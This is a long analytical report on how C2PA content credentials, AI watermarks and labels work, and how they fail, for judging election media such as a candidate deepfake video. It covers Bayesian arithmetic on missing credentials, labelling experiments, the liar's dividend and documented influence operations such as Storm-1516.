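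C2PA compares its system with the certificates that secure websites, which have worked for decades. A commenter on Hacker News argued that no government is known to have forced a web certificate authority to issue a false certificate and then used it to intercept traffic. But in 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities.

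The owner of a website can complain if someone impersonates it with a false certificate, but when a state-influenced company signs fakes in its own product's name, there is no impersonated owner to complain.

A state can also run its own list of trusted certificate authorities. C2PA lets validators add authorities, so a government could require every phone sold in the country to accept the national one. A video signed with a certificate from that authority would then be "Trusted" on those phones but only "Valid" on a phone that uses C2PA's list. In 2019 Kazakhstan told internet users to install a state certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic, and the main browser makers blocked it. Blocking worked because people used those companies' browsers. It would be harder where the state controls the phones, the app stores and the social networks. The national list would mostly mislead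 the state's own citizens, but screenshots of a "Trusted" result would also spread abroad.

Adding products to the list also weakens it, because a forger needs only one bad signer. If each of 50 listed products had an independent 2% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the Nikon and Pixel cases suggest it isn't too high.

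C2PA allows a validator built for a limited set of sources to accept only the certificate authorities that certify those sources. An election authority could use a short list of accepted authorities for material from news organisations and official bodies it already knows, and check any other signer by name. If the candidate video arrived with a "Trusted" credential from an unfamiliar app, the official would ask who makes the app, where the company is based, and whether the witness can hand over the phone.

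## Working out what a missing credential tells you

The candidate video will probably reach the official with no credential. A valid capture credential supports a definite claim about where a file came from, but a missing one doesn't show that the file is fake. The credential may be missing because the video is a hostile fake, but also because it was filmed on an old phone, a platform stripped the credential, or a witness switched signing off for fear of the police.

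*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a C2PA manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". C2PA's explainer is less definite. It answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge an item purely on whether it has them. How much the official can learn from a missing credential depends mostly on how many honest people sign their media.

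### The arithmetic of unmarked content

Three quantities matter:

- *f* is the share of all items that are fake.
- *s* is the share of fakes that arrive without an AI mark.
- *c* is the share of genuine items that arrive with a capture credential.

An unmarked item is either a fake without an AI mark or a genuine recording without a capture credential. The fakes make up *f*·*s* of all items and the genuine recordings make up (1−*f*)(1−*c*), so

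P(fake | unmarked) = *f*·*s* / (*f*·*s* + (1−*f*)(1−*c*))

This assumes that no fake carries a false capture credential and that no genuine item carries an AI mark.

If *f* is 10%, 1,000 posts contain 100 fakes and 900 genuine items. That rate is close to the 43 deepfakes in 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on subjects such as war and politicians. If 40% of the fakes have no AI mark and 10% of the genuine items have a capture credential, 40 fakes and 810 genuine items are unmarked. An unmarked post then has a 40 in 850, or 4.7%, chance of being fake. This is lower than the 10% chance for the average post because 60 of the 100 fakes carry AI marks.

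If all the fakes are unmarked, the chance rises only slightly, from the official's initial 10% to 11% (100 in 910). The table shows how this chance changes as more honest people sign.

| Genuine items with a capture credential (*c*) | Chance that an unmarked item is fake, if 40% of fakes are unmarked | Chance that an unmarked item is fake, if all fakes are unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 11% |
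| 50% | 8.2% | 18% |
| 80% | 18% | 36% |
| 95% | 47% | 69% |

Even when half of all genuine items carry a credential, more than four in five unmarked items are genuine. A missing credential becomes informative only when nearly all genuine items are signed.

The right value of *s* depends on which fakes the official has in mind. In the September upload test, platforms left 39% of new AI files unlabelled, so 40% is a fair guess for people who don't try to hide their use of AI. For someone trying to ruin a candidate, 100% is a safer assumption.

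The official also has evidence about the candidate video beyond the pool of posts it came from. An equivalent form of the formula is easier to use for a single file. It multiplies the odds of a fake, as judged from all the other evidence, by *s*/(1−*c*). If those odds are even and *s* is 100%, the chance of a fake rises from 50% to 53% when *c* is 10% (a multiplier of 1.11), and to 95% when *c* is 95% (a multiplier of 20).

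### How many genuine items carry a credential now

The value of *c* today is far below 10%. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, which tracks images on news sites, had found a manifest in 15 of the 6,845 images it had checked by July 2026, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any. *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, a summer 2026 essay by the software engineer Goedecke, cites a similarly low figure from FotoForensics, a site that analyses uploaded pictures. Roughly 600 of the 900,000 images the site processes in a year are signed, and nearly all of the 600 are AI-made.

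Neither sample represents all photography. But if *c* were as high as 0.1% and every fake were unmarked, a missing credential would raise the chance that a photo is fake from 10% to 10.01%.

Selling more cameras that sign their recordings would not be enough to change this, because *c* counts only the credentials that reach the viewer. If 95% of genuine recordings had a credential at capture and platforms deleted half of those credentials, *c* would be 47.5%. An unmarked item would then have a 17% chance of being fake, compared with 69% if platforms kept all the credentials.

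A credential that conflicts with its file may be a better lead than a missing one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that a missing credential leaves the origin unresolved, while a conflict between the content and its signed history gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. This applies to substantive conflicts, such as a capture date before the building in the background existed. A bare hash mismatch, like the one IPTC found among its 15 manifests, is a weaker lead because ordinary re-encoding is the usual cause.

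### What forged credentials do to the numbers

Now let a share *g* of the fakes carry a false capture credential, obtained by one of the routes that Buchanan and others demonstrated. The chance that an item with a capture credential is fake is

P(fake | capture credential) = *f*·*g* / (*f*·*g* + (1−*f*)*c*)

With *f* and *c* both at 10%, 90 of the 900 genuine posts have a credential. If 1% of the 100 fakes also have one, then 1 of the 91 posts with a credential is fake, or 1.1%, and a credential is strong evidence that a post is genuine. If 20% of the fakes have one, then 20 of the 110 posts with a credential are fake, or 18%, and a post with a credential is more likely to be fake than the average post. Posts without a credential would be slightly less likely to be fake than average, since 80 of those 890 posts are fake, or 9%.

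A credential is evidence that an item is genuine only if fakes have one less often than genuine items do, that is, if *g* is smaller than *c*. Widespread honest signing therefore makes forgery less damaging. With *c* at 95%, forged credentials on 20% of fakes would leave only a 2.3% chance that a credentialed item is fake. Today *c* is far lower. If 0.1% of genuine items have a credential, one forgery per thousand fakes is enough to make the average credential useless as evidence. *g* is also hard to measure, because a successful forgery looks like a real capture.

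The official can avoid this problem by checking who signed the item. Suppose a newspaper's credential appears on 1% of genuine items and a forger gets it onto one fake in 100,000. About one in 9,000 items with that credential would then be fake. Averages over the whole trust list hide differences between signers, which is another reason for an authority to keep its own short list.

### The argument that honest people will sign

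Some economists would expect *c* to rise without compulsion. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how voluntary disclosure can become complete. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises the argument as it applies to company reporting.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors value any firm that reveals nothing at the average, 50. Every firm above 50 gains by revealing its quality. Investors then know that a silent firm is below 50 and value it at 25, so every firm above 25 reveals its quality too. This repeats until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by revealing, so investors can infer that a silent firm has the lowest quality.

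If disclosure is costly, the process stops early. Suppose revealing its quality costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points. A firm of quality 20 then ends up with 10 points whether it discloses or stays silent, because investors value silent firms at their average quality, and the firms between 0 and 20 average 10. So a fifth of the firms never disclose, and half of those are better than investors assume.

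The same reasoning gives people with genuine footage a reason to sign it, because a credential removes the doubt that attaches to an unmarked file. In the table above, if every fake is unmarked, the chance that an unmarked file is fake is 11% when a tenth of honest people sign and 69% when nearly all of them do. Each new signer makes unsigned footage from everyone else more suspect. This assumes that viewers draw the inference the arithmetic supports, which experiments would need to test.

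A missing credential is grounds for suspicion only if signing is safe, takes little money or effort, and is available to everyone with genuine footage. Viewers must also find the signature credible and know that the person could have signed, because otherwise the missing credential has an innocent explanation.

These conditions nearly hold for a news agency in a stable democracy, but signing has only recently become available to most people. When Goedecke wrote, Google's Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photos by default. Apple's Reference Image is an opt-in mode, so most iPhone photos will still be unsigned, and a missing signature will mean little. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes a camera maker that planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence.

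Even people with the right equipment have had trouble with credentials. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025), a photographer and software developer who supports C2PA, found that neither Lightroom nor Photoshop could handle his Pixel 10's credentials. The signed Leica photo he used as his example gave the wrong capture date because the photographer had not set the date on the borrowed camera.

### Witnesses who cannot or dare not sign

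The condition that disclosure is safe fails for the people whose footage may matter most. Somebody who films police beating a protester has two audiences. A court or a foreign newsroom wants as much provenance as possible, and the police want it too, to find the person who filmed them. The post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is about an exception to full disclosure in which the sender is uncertain what the audience prefers. A witness in a repressive state faces a worse problem, knowing that part of the audience is hostile.

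How much a credential reveals depends on the device. The Leica credential that Bray opened contained 29 items of ordinary camera data, including the camera body's serial number. He could see it as useful provenance or as "a potentially lethal privacy risk".

Google designed the Pixel's photo credentials to avoid identifying the photographer. Each key signs a single photo, so nobody can connect two photos by their keys. Google issues certificates without asking for a user account and has a policy of not logging details, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a person.

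*Privacy for C2PA signers* explains that single-use certificates hide the link between pictures from viewers but not from the issuer. The standard accepts only X.509 certificates, the type that secures websites, for its main signature, and an authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. A Pixel owner's protection from Google therefore depends on Google keeping to its policy, and an owner whose certificates came from an authority under a hostile government's control would have no protection.

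There are better ways to hide a signer's identity. With a BBS signature, a photographer could prove they belong to a news agency without revealing which member took the picture. With a zero-knowledge proof, they could prove they signed with a valid certificate from a trusted authority without showing the certificate. *Privacy for C2PA signers* includes working prototypes of both. But the C2PA standard doesn't support BBS signatures, and today's validators can't read a manifest that uses the zero-knowledge method, so an ordinary checking tool wouldn't help a witness who used either.

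Removing sensitive details afterwards is only a partial remedy. The World Privacy Forum explains that C2PA doesn't let a later signer delete the list of actions. C2PA admits in its assessment of possible harms that people may find deleted details if a watermark or fingerprint leads them to a stored earlier version. Durable credentials, which restore provenance data that platforms strip, can therefore expose details that a witness removed. In the same assessment, C2PA accepts that governments may misuse the system and that tools built on it may contribute to human rights violations.

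A state could also make matters worse by legally requiring personal identification in a file's provenance. WITNESS (2025) worries that governments might do this, and argues that credentials should record how someone made a file, not who made it. In July 2026 WITNESS published a report with seven scenarios in which provenance systems could help someone identify, profile or watch the people who use them. Apple (2026) similarly criticizes C2PA-based approaches, saying they can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a device or a person. Apple was promoting its own alternative, and according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers objected that the alternative's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

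Goedecke is more optimistic about whistleblowers. They already strip ordinary metadata and can strip a credential as easily, and those who keep it can use it to answer the charge that their picture is AI-made. But a whistleblower can't get both benefits from one published copy, because stripping the credential for safety also removes that answer. A partial solution is to give the signed original in confidence to a newsroom, which checks it and publishes a copy under its own signature. This already works without new cryptography for a witness who can reach a newsroom that the public trusts.

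If signing does become normal, ignoring every unmarked post would still mean missing some genuine ones. In the 1,000-post example, with 95% of genuine items signed and every fake unmarked, someone who did this would avoid 100 fakes and lose 45 genuine recordings. Those 45 would come disproportionately from people with old phones or reasons to hide.

A worldwide figure for *c* would also be wrong for some places. Suppose signing reached 95% worldwide but only 5% in a country where police search people's phones. An official who applied the worldwide figure to an unmarked video from that country would put the chance of a fake at 69%, when the correct figure is about 10%.

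### Whether a signed minority is enough

Goedecke thinks C2PA is a good idea but will be useless until a photo with no signature is "rare and suspicious". That requires every camera and phone maker to sign by default and every social network to keep the credentials. He thinks this is realistic because he expects European regulation to extend from AI output to all images, but he expects it to take many years.

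Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) identify a similar requirement in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, where they consider people stripping credentials from content. Deleting a credential has no downside unless a checker treats its absence as suspicious, which a checker can do only if genuine content has credentials too. They doubt that this can work when some parties are adversarial and many different hosts would have to preserve and interpret the records.

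One proposal is to use watermarks to measure how much AI content is circulating, much as epidemiologists test wastewater, rather than to judge single items. If an election authority scanned election posts and found AI watermarks in 6% of them, at least 6% would be AI-made. If 40% of AI-made posts carry no watermark, the true figure would be 10%. The scan would count satire and harmless illustrations as well as fakes, and it would miss operations that use unmarked models.

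Others think signing is useful even when few people do it. Gregory says that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, when hardly any cameras signed what they recorded. The tools were meant to let someone with real footage answer a denial, which doesn't depend on whether other people sign. In C2PA's example, readers can confirm that a picture came unaltered from a well-known publisher, even if no other publisher signs.

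Bray applies this to newsrooms, which could check the credentials on pictures from their own photographers and look closely at any that failed. He goes further for social media, saying that missing credentials on shocking content should be "a big red flag". That isn't justified while social networks strip the metadata from nearly every photo. It might become reasonable if platforms adopted his proposal to add, with the user's consent, a credential naming the account that first uploaded a file.

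The two sides disagree mostly because they are thinking of different kinds of picture. For pictures on a social network in general, *c* is the share of all genuine pictures that arrive signed, and no single organisation can raise it much. For pictures that claim to come from one newspaper's staff, *c* is the share of that staff's pictures that arrive signed, and the editor can raise it to nearly 100% by ordering staff to sign their pictures. Suppose that 99% of genuine staff pictures arrive signed, and that 1% of the pictures sent in under staff names come from impostors, all unsigned. An unsigned picture would then have about an even chance of coming from an impostor. The newspaper can therefore treat a missing signature as a warning without waiting for anyone else to adopt the standard.

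Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unmarked content as credentials spread. They suggest that checking tools might then start to state explicitly that a file's provenance cannot be established, and that people would need other evidence to determine whether, for example, a bystander's film of an atrocity is real.

The official should therefore ask who is supposed to have filmed the meeting before weighing the missing credential. If the video is attributed to a newspaper that signs everything, the official should call the newspaper and ask why this file has no signature. If a guest at the meeting is said to have filmed it on an ordinary phone, the missing credential is no reason to doubt it.

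## Measuring how partial labelling changes what viewers believe

The official can calculate how little a missing credential means, but most voters will see the candidate video in a feed where only some posts are labelled. Most experiments on such feeds have tested AI labels, while others have tested warnings that content is false, misleading or a deepfake. Only one of the experiments below showed people something like a Content Credential.

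### The implied truth effect

Research on partial labelling began with fact-checking. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published experiments in which they attached warnings to some false headlines but not others. According to figures in Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the labelled headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning rose by 0.011, about a third as much. Pennycook and colleagues called this rise the implied truth effect.

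A headline may lack a warning because a fact-checker found it accurate or because nobody has checked it. Readers who give any weight to the first explanation will trust the headline a little more. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persisted even after the researchers explained their labelling policy to participants. It went away when the researchers also marked some headlines "Verified", presumably because readers could then tell that an unlabelled headline had not been checked.

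First Draft asked in *There are lots of ways to label AI content* whether AI labels would have an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now call this the implied authenticity effect, the tendency to trust unlabelled content more because other content is labelled.

This tendency is partly rational. If platforms label a third of fakes, about the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on risky subjects, an unlabelled post is less likely to be fake than the average post. Viewers are therefore right on average to trust unlabelled posts slightly more, but this misleads them about fakes like the candidate video, whose maker would have taken care to avoid a label.

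### Provenance displays and label designs

Feng and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to C2PA. They showed 595 people in the US and UK provenance information, such as who made a picture and when someone edited it. This information often made people doubt deceptive media, especially pictures assembled from several sources. But when the display said that the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest media. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that these participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. This supports C2PA's advice not to display data from a credential that fails validation, since ordinary re-encoding breaks many honest credentials.

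Gamage and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI label designs on 911 people, varying the tone, colour and icons, position and detail. All ten led people to believe that the content was made or edited with AI, but people trusted some designs more than others. None changed how willing people were to engage with the post. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a smaller experiment with 105 people, found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent but also did not change engagement.

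### What happens to unlabelled posts

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the implied authenticity effect directly, using AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six posts had images made or altered by AI, and the other six had real photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

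On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered belief in the labelled image by about 0.09 (0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations). Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth as much.

Most of that increase seems to have come from real photographs, which gained 0.024. Unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Honest publishers would welcome more trust in real photographs, but the experiment was too small to show whether the effect differed between real and AI images. The sample was also young, with an average age of 31 and only four people aged 65 or older.

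Other experiments with AI labels gave mixed results:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic.
- Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. They attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic, but they also made people more sceptical of everything that followed.
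- Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested text headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. They did not find the effect, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a related side effect. In April 2025 they showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, about half in the US and half in the EU. Twelve posts had a real photograph and twelve had an AI image, and each set contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

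In the two groups with labels, people were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Every AI image in the second group had a label, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation. People may have assumed that the platform would label anything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI so that they stopped looking for older tricks. This matters to election authorities because an old photograph with a new caption can mislead voters, and no AI label would apply to it.

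### What happens to true claims with a label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images helped people reject false claims, as intended. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But they were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their *d*′, a measure of this ability that is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two apart, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with no leaning towards "true" or "false" would be right about 59% of the time at the first score and 58% at the second. The loss is small and barely reached statistical significance, but the labels clearly did not make people think harder about whether the claims were true.

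The large study of political posts also found that labels made people less likely to believe true posts and less willing to share them. Altay and Gilardi found the same for headlines, including ones written by humans, though the effect was about a third as large as that of a "False" label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy in a sample of 3,861 people chosen to represent UK adults, so the effect is less likely to be limited to people who sign up for online surveys.

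A platform could avoid some of this harm by making clear that an AI label describes the picture, not the claim. But The Debrief reports an experiment on science posts in which AI labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. Labels usually make false content less credible, and if this reversal proved general, it would be hard to fix with a better label.

### Why the studies disagree

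The studies measured different things. Sanderson and colleagues asked separately who had made an image and whether the post was true, and labels changed only the answer about who made it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured persuasion. Its 1,601 American participants read an AI-written message about a public policy and were told that an AI model had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases. A label can therefore disclose that AI wrote a message without making the message less persuasive.

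A label's wording also matters, though not consistently. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in an earlier US experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the German experiment, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost the same effect, perhaps because the text under both labels said that AI had made the media. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that labels about potential harm discourage sharing better than labels about AI origin alone.

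An experiment can only detect effects on the kinds of posts it includes. Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants only misleading AI images, so their experiment could show that labels reduce belief in fakes, but not whether they also reduce belief in true posts or real photographs. Studies that included such posts and photographs found more side effects.

The implied authenticity effect is also small enough for a study to miss. If each person rated only one post, an experiment would need about 4,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.057 standard deviations. Pawelczyk and colleagues needed fewer because each person rated 12 posts. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

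### How much labelling is enough

None of these experiments varied only the share of AI content that was labelled, which would directly test partial adoption. The closest comparison is between the second and third groups of the Höltervennhoff study. The second group saw labels on all six AI images of each type, and the third saw them on only four. But the third group also saw false labels on two of every six real photographs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of missing labels from that of false ones. Belief in posts with real photographs did not differ significantly between the two groups.

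Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, varied the share of fakes people saw, not the share labelled, and found no significant effect.

In an experiment, Jakesch and colleagues presented human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either AI or humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when people thought they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The effect of a label may therefore change as people learn how much of their feed is AI-made.

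A rough calculation shows what is at stake. If a platform labels a share *p* of fakes, each label lowers belief by *b*, and each unlabelled fake gains *u*, the average change in belief in a fake is

−*b*·*p* + *u*·(1−*p*)

The average change in belief in fakes is zero when *p* = *u*/(*b* + *u*). In the German figures, *b* is 0.09. Using the estimate of *u* for AI images (0.011), labels reduce average belief in fakes once the platform labels more than 11% of them. Using the estimate for all unlabelled images (0.019), the threshold is 17%. If the platform labelled 33% of fakes, average belief in them would fall by about 0.02 in either case.

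The calculation holds *u* constant whatever share of fakes is labelled, but *u* probably varies. It may rise with *p*, because viewers who think that a platform catches nearly every fake have more reason to trust what it leaves unlabelled. The average also doesn't show who benefits. A hostile state that never marks its fakes gets the increase *u* on all of them without the loss *b*.

### Belief that persists after a warning

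Labelling the candidate video correctly might not undo its damage. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings on a very similar video. In it, a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits that he took a bribe. The researchers made a real version with an actor and a deepfake with another actor's face.

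In the second experiment, 275 Americans each saw one version, with or without a warning beforehand, and rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific warning that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

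A control group that saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise gave an average rating of −0.29. Measured against that baseline, the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence.

Across the three experiments, 129 people received a warning, watched a deepfake and said they thought it was fake. About half (64) still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty. The third experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, so the result doesn't depend on one video.

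These experiments were small, with 34 to 48 people in each group of the second one, and the people in the videos were fictional. Participants may have assumed that the official was meant to be guilty in the story, and so treated even a fake video as evidence about the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. But Petrova's study of political candidates, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), had a similar result, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

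Adding attacks on the speaker's credibility to a deepfake warning may not make it more effective either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested this on a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses someone else of a crime, and found no added effect.

The general warning is the worst option in the table. It did not convince people that the video was fake, but it lowered the guilt rating even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings at all. An election authority that reminds voters to beware of deepfakes just before polling day could therefore weaken the effect of genuine evidence against a candidate.

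### The liar's dividend

Even if the candidate video is real, the campaign may benefit from calling it fake. The benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The politician then either said nothing or called the story misinformation. One version of this claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

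For scandals that people read about, both claims raised support for the politician, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across the experiments. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims raised support even among people who backed the other party.

For scandals on video, three of four tests found no significant gain in support. The exception was the claim that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022 but had produced no significant gain on video in 2021. More people had heard of deepfakes by 2022, but that test also took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* warns that false claims may become more effective as people learn more about deepfakes. All the tests are now at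 least four years old, and fake video has improved greatly since then, so an official should not count on voters to believe a real video.

A false claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. It did not do significantly better than a plain denial, so part of the gain may come from denial itself. In another experiment, fact-checking removed the gains. A capture credential might help a fact-checker do that, but none of these experiments included a label or credential.

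A false AI label on a genuine video could help a liar more than the liar's own denial. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, people who saw the real bribery video with a specific deepfake warning tended to think it was fake. In the third experiment, the same warning had no significant effect on viewers of the real influencer video. The bribery video looked like secret footage, which may be easier to doubt than someone talking directly to the camera. If so, a false label would do the most damage to genuine evidence like the candidate video.

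### What a platform should measure first

Before introducing labels, a platform should test them on a random sample of its users, split into groups that see 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of AI posts labelled. Comparing the groups would show whether the implied authenticity effect grows with coverage. Nobody should run this test with harmful fakes in a live feed before an election, so the platform could use simulated feeds, tell participants afterwards which posts were fake, and finish months before polling day.

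The platform should record belief separately for five kinds of post, because an average can hide damage to one of them:

- fakes with a label
- fakes without a label
- true claims illustrated with labelled AI images
- false claims illustrated with real photographs
- real recordings that carry an AI label by mistake.

The platform should also ask separate questions about whether AI made a picture, whether the event happened and what people think of the politician, since labels can change one answer without changing the others. It can measure sharing directly, whereas most researchers have to ask people what they would share. It should repeat the questions weeks later and make sure enough older people take part.

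Some test groups should see a label for camera footage as well as an AI label. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" or "Verified" label, because the "Verified" label removed the implied truth effect for headlines. Such a label might do the same for pictures, but it could also make viewers distrust genuine recordings by people who cannot sign them. In January 2026, Young and colleagues were still asking C2PA and its members to study how people use and interpret provenance displays.

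With these results, a platform could put its own values of *b* and *u* into the formula and compare the break-even share with the share of fakes it actually labels. If it labels less than the break-even share, the labels are making people believe the average fake more, and the platform should improve its detection before showing labels to everyone. Even above the break-even share, it should check that the drop in belief in fakes outweighs the drop in belief in true posts.

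## Comparing the standard with what election influence operations have used

A label can warn viewers about a fake only if the fake has a mark that someone reads. The people who run influence operations, which are covert, coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion, choose their own material, and much of it isn't made with AI. Four questions show whether an AI mark could have helped in a particular case:

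1. Did AI make the part of the content that deceived people?
2. If so, whose tool made it, and does that tool mark its output?
3. Would the mark have survived on the way to voters?
4. Could someone have read it and told the public before the vote?

The mark fails if the answer to any of the questions is "no". The table applies the questions to eight documented cases. Investigators link the first six to Russia, but nobody has linked the last two to a state.

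| Case | Who was behind it | What deceived people | AI tool | Could an AI mark have warned voters in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot video, Pennsylvania, October 2024 | Storm-1516, a Russian operation | Staged film of someone tearing up ballots | None known | No, because a camera filmed real actions |
| Fake news sites aimed at the US, France and Germany, 2025 | CopyCop, another name for Storm-1516 | Slanted articles and forged documents | The operators' own copies of Llama 3, for the articles | No, because the operators controlled the model |
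| Operation Overload, several countries, 2024 to 2025 | Pro-Russian operators | AI images, and cloned voices over real footage | Free consumer tools | Sometimes, if the tool added a mark and the platform read it |
| Moldovan parliamentary election, September 2025 | A former editor at Russian state media | Articles and posts with false claims about the president | Claude, for text | No, because readers saw ordinary news text |
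| Hungarian parliamentary election, April 2026 | Storm-1516 | A claim about a book that does not exist | None needed | No |
| US Senate race in Texas, October 2026 | Storm-1516 | Video of a false accuser, probably with a swapped face | Not identified | Only if the tool added a mark and X read it |
| Slovak parliamentary election, September 2023 | Unknown | Audio of a party leader, probably fake | Not identified | Very unlikely |
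| New Hampshire primary, January 2024 | An American political consultant | Phone calls in a cloned voice | ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service | No, because a phone call shows no label |

An AI mark could have warned voters in at most two of the eight cases, and only with some luck. These cases are well known, not randomly sampled, so the ratio can't be used as an estimate for all operations. The marks fail for different reasons, and better watermarks would fix only some of these failures.

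### Actors and swapped faces

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 operations carried out up to March 2025 by the influence campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. It found deepfakes and videos of varying quality, some with amateur actors, and concluded that the main aim was to discredit Ukraine's government. The campaign also attacks European politicians, especially around elections.

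Darren Linvill, who studies the operation at Clemson University, calls its method narrative laundering. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), he explains its three steps. The operators invent a story and put it online, then use influencers to bring it to people who are likely to believe it. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

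The Pennsylvania ballot video shows that the first step does not require AI. It appeared to show someone destroying ballots cast for Donald Trump. Officials in Bucks County, the supposed location, exposed it as fake within hours because the ballots and envelopes were not the ones the county used. An AI mark could not apply to this video, and a phone that supports C2PA would have given it a valid capture credential.

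More recent videos mix real actors with AI. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), Linvill considers actors with AI-swapped faces a hallmark of Storm-1516. The Texas video, which falsely accused the Democratic candidate James Talarico of misconduct, followed this timetable:

1. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an X account with few followers posted two videos. The account was about a month old. Its profile gave a US location, but X warned that it might be using a proxy.
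2. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately.
3. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. Researchers had seen them spread earlier Storm-1516 stories.
4. Within 24 hours of the first post, the video had about 857,000 views.
5. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the first account and one of the large ones. The other two had deleted their posts.

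An AI mark could have helped most in the 12 hours before the large accounts joined in. If the face-swapping tool had added one, X could have read it at upload and labelled the video before most viewers saw it. But people can run face-swapping software on their own computers, and X labelled only 41% of uploads in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test.

An election official could have checked for SynthID watermarks on the website that Google opened to everyone on 7 October, which covers Google's own AI and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The partners include OpenAI and Nvidia (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*). A match would have given the official something definite to announce, but a negative result would have ruled out very little.

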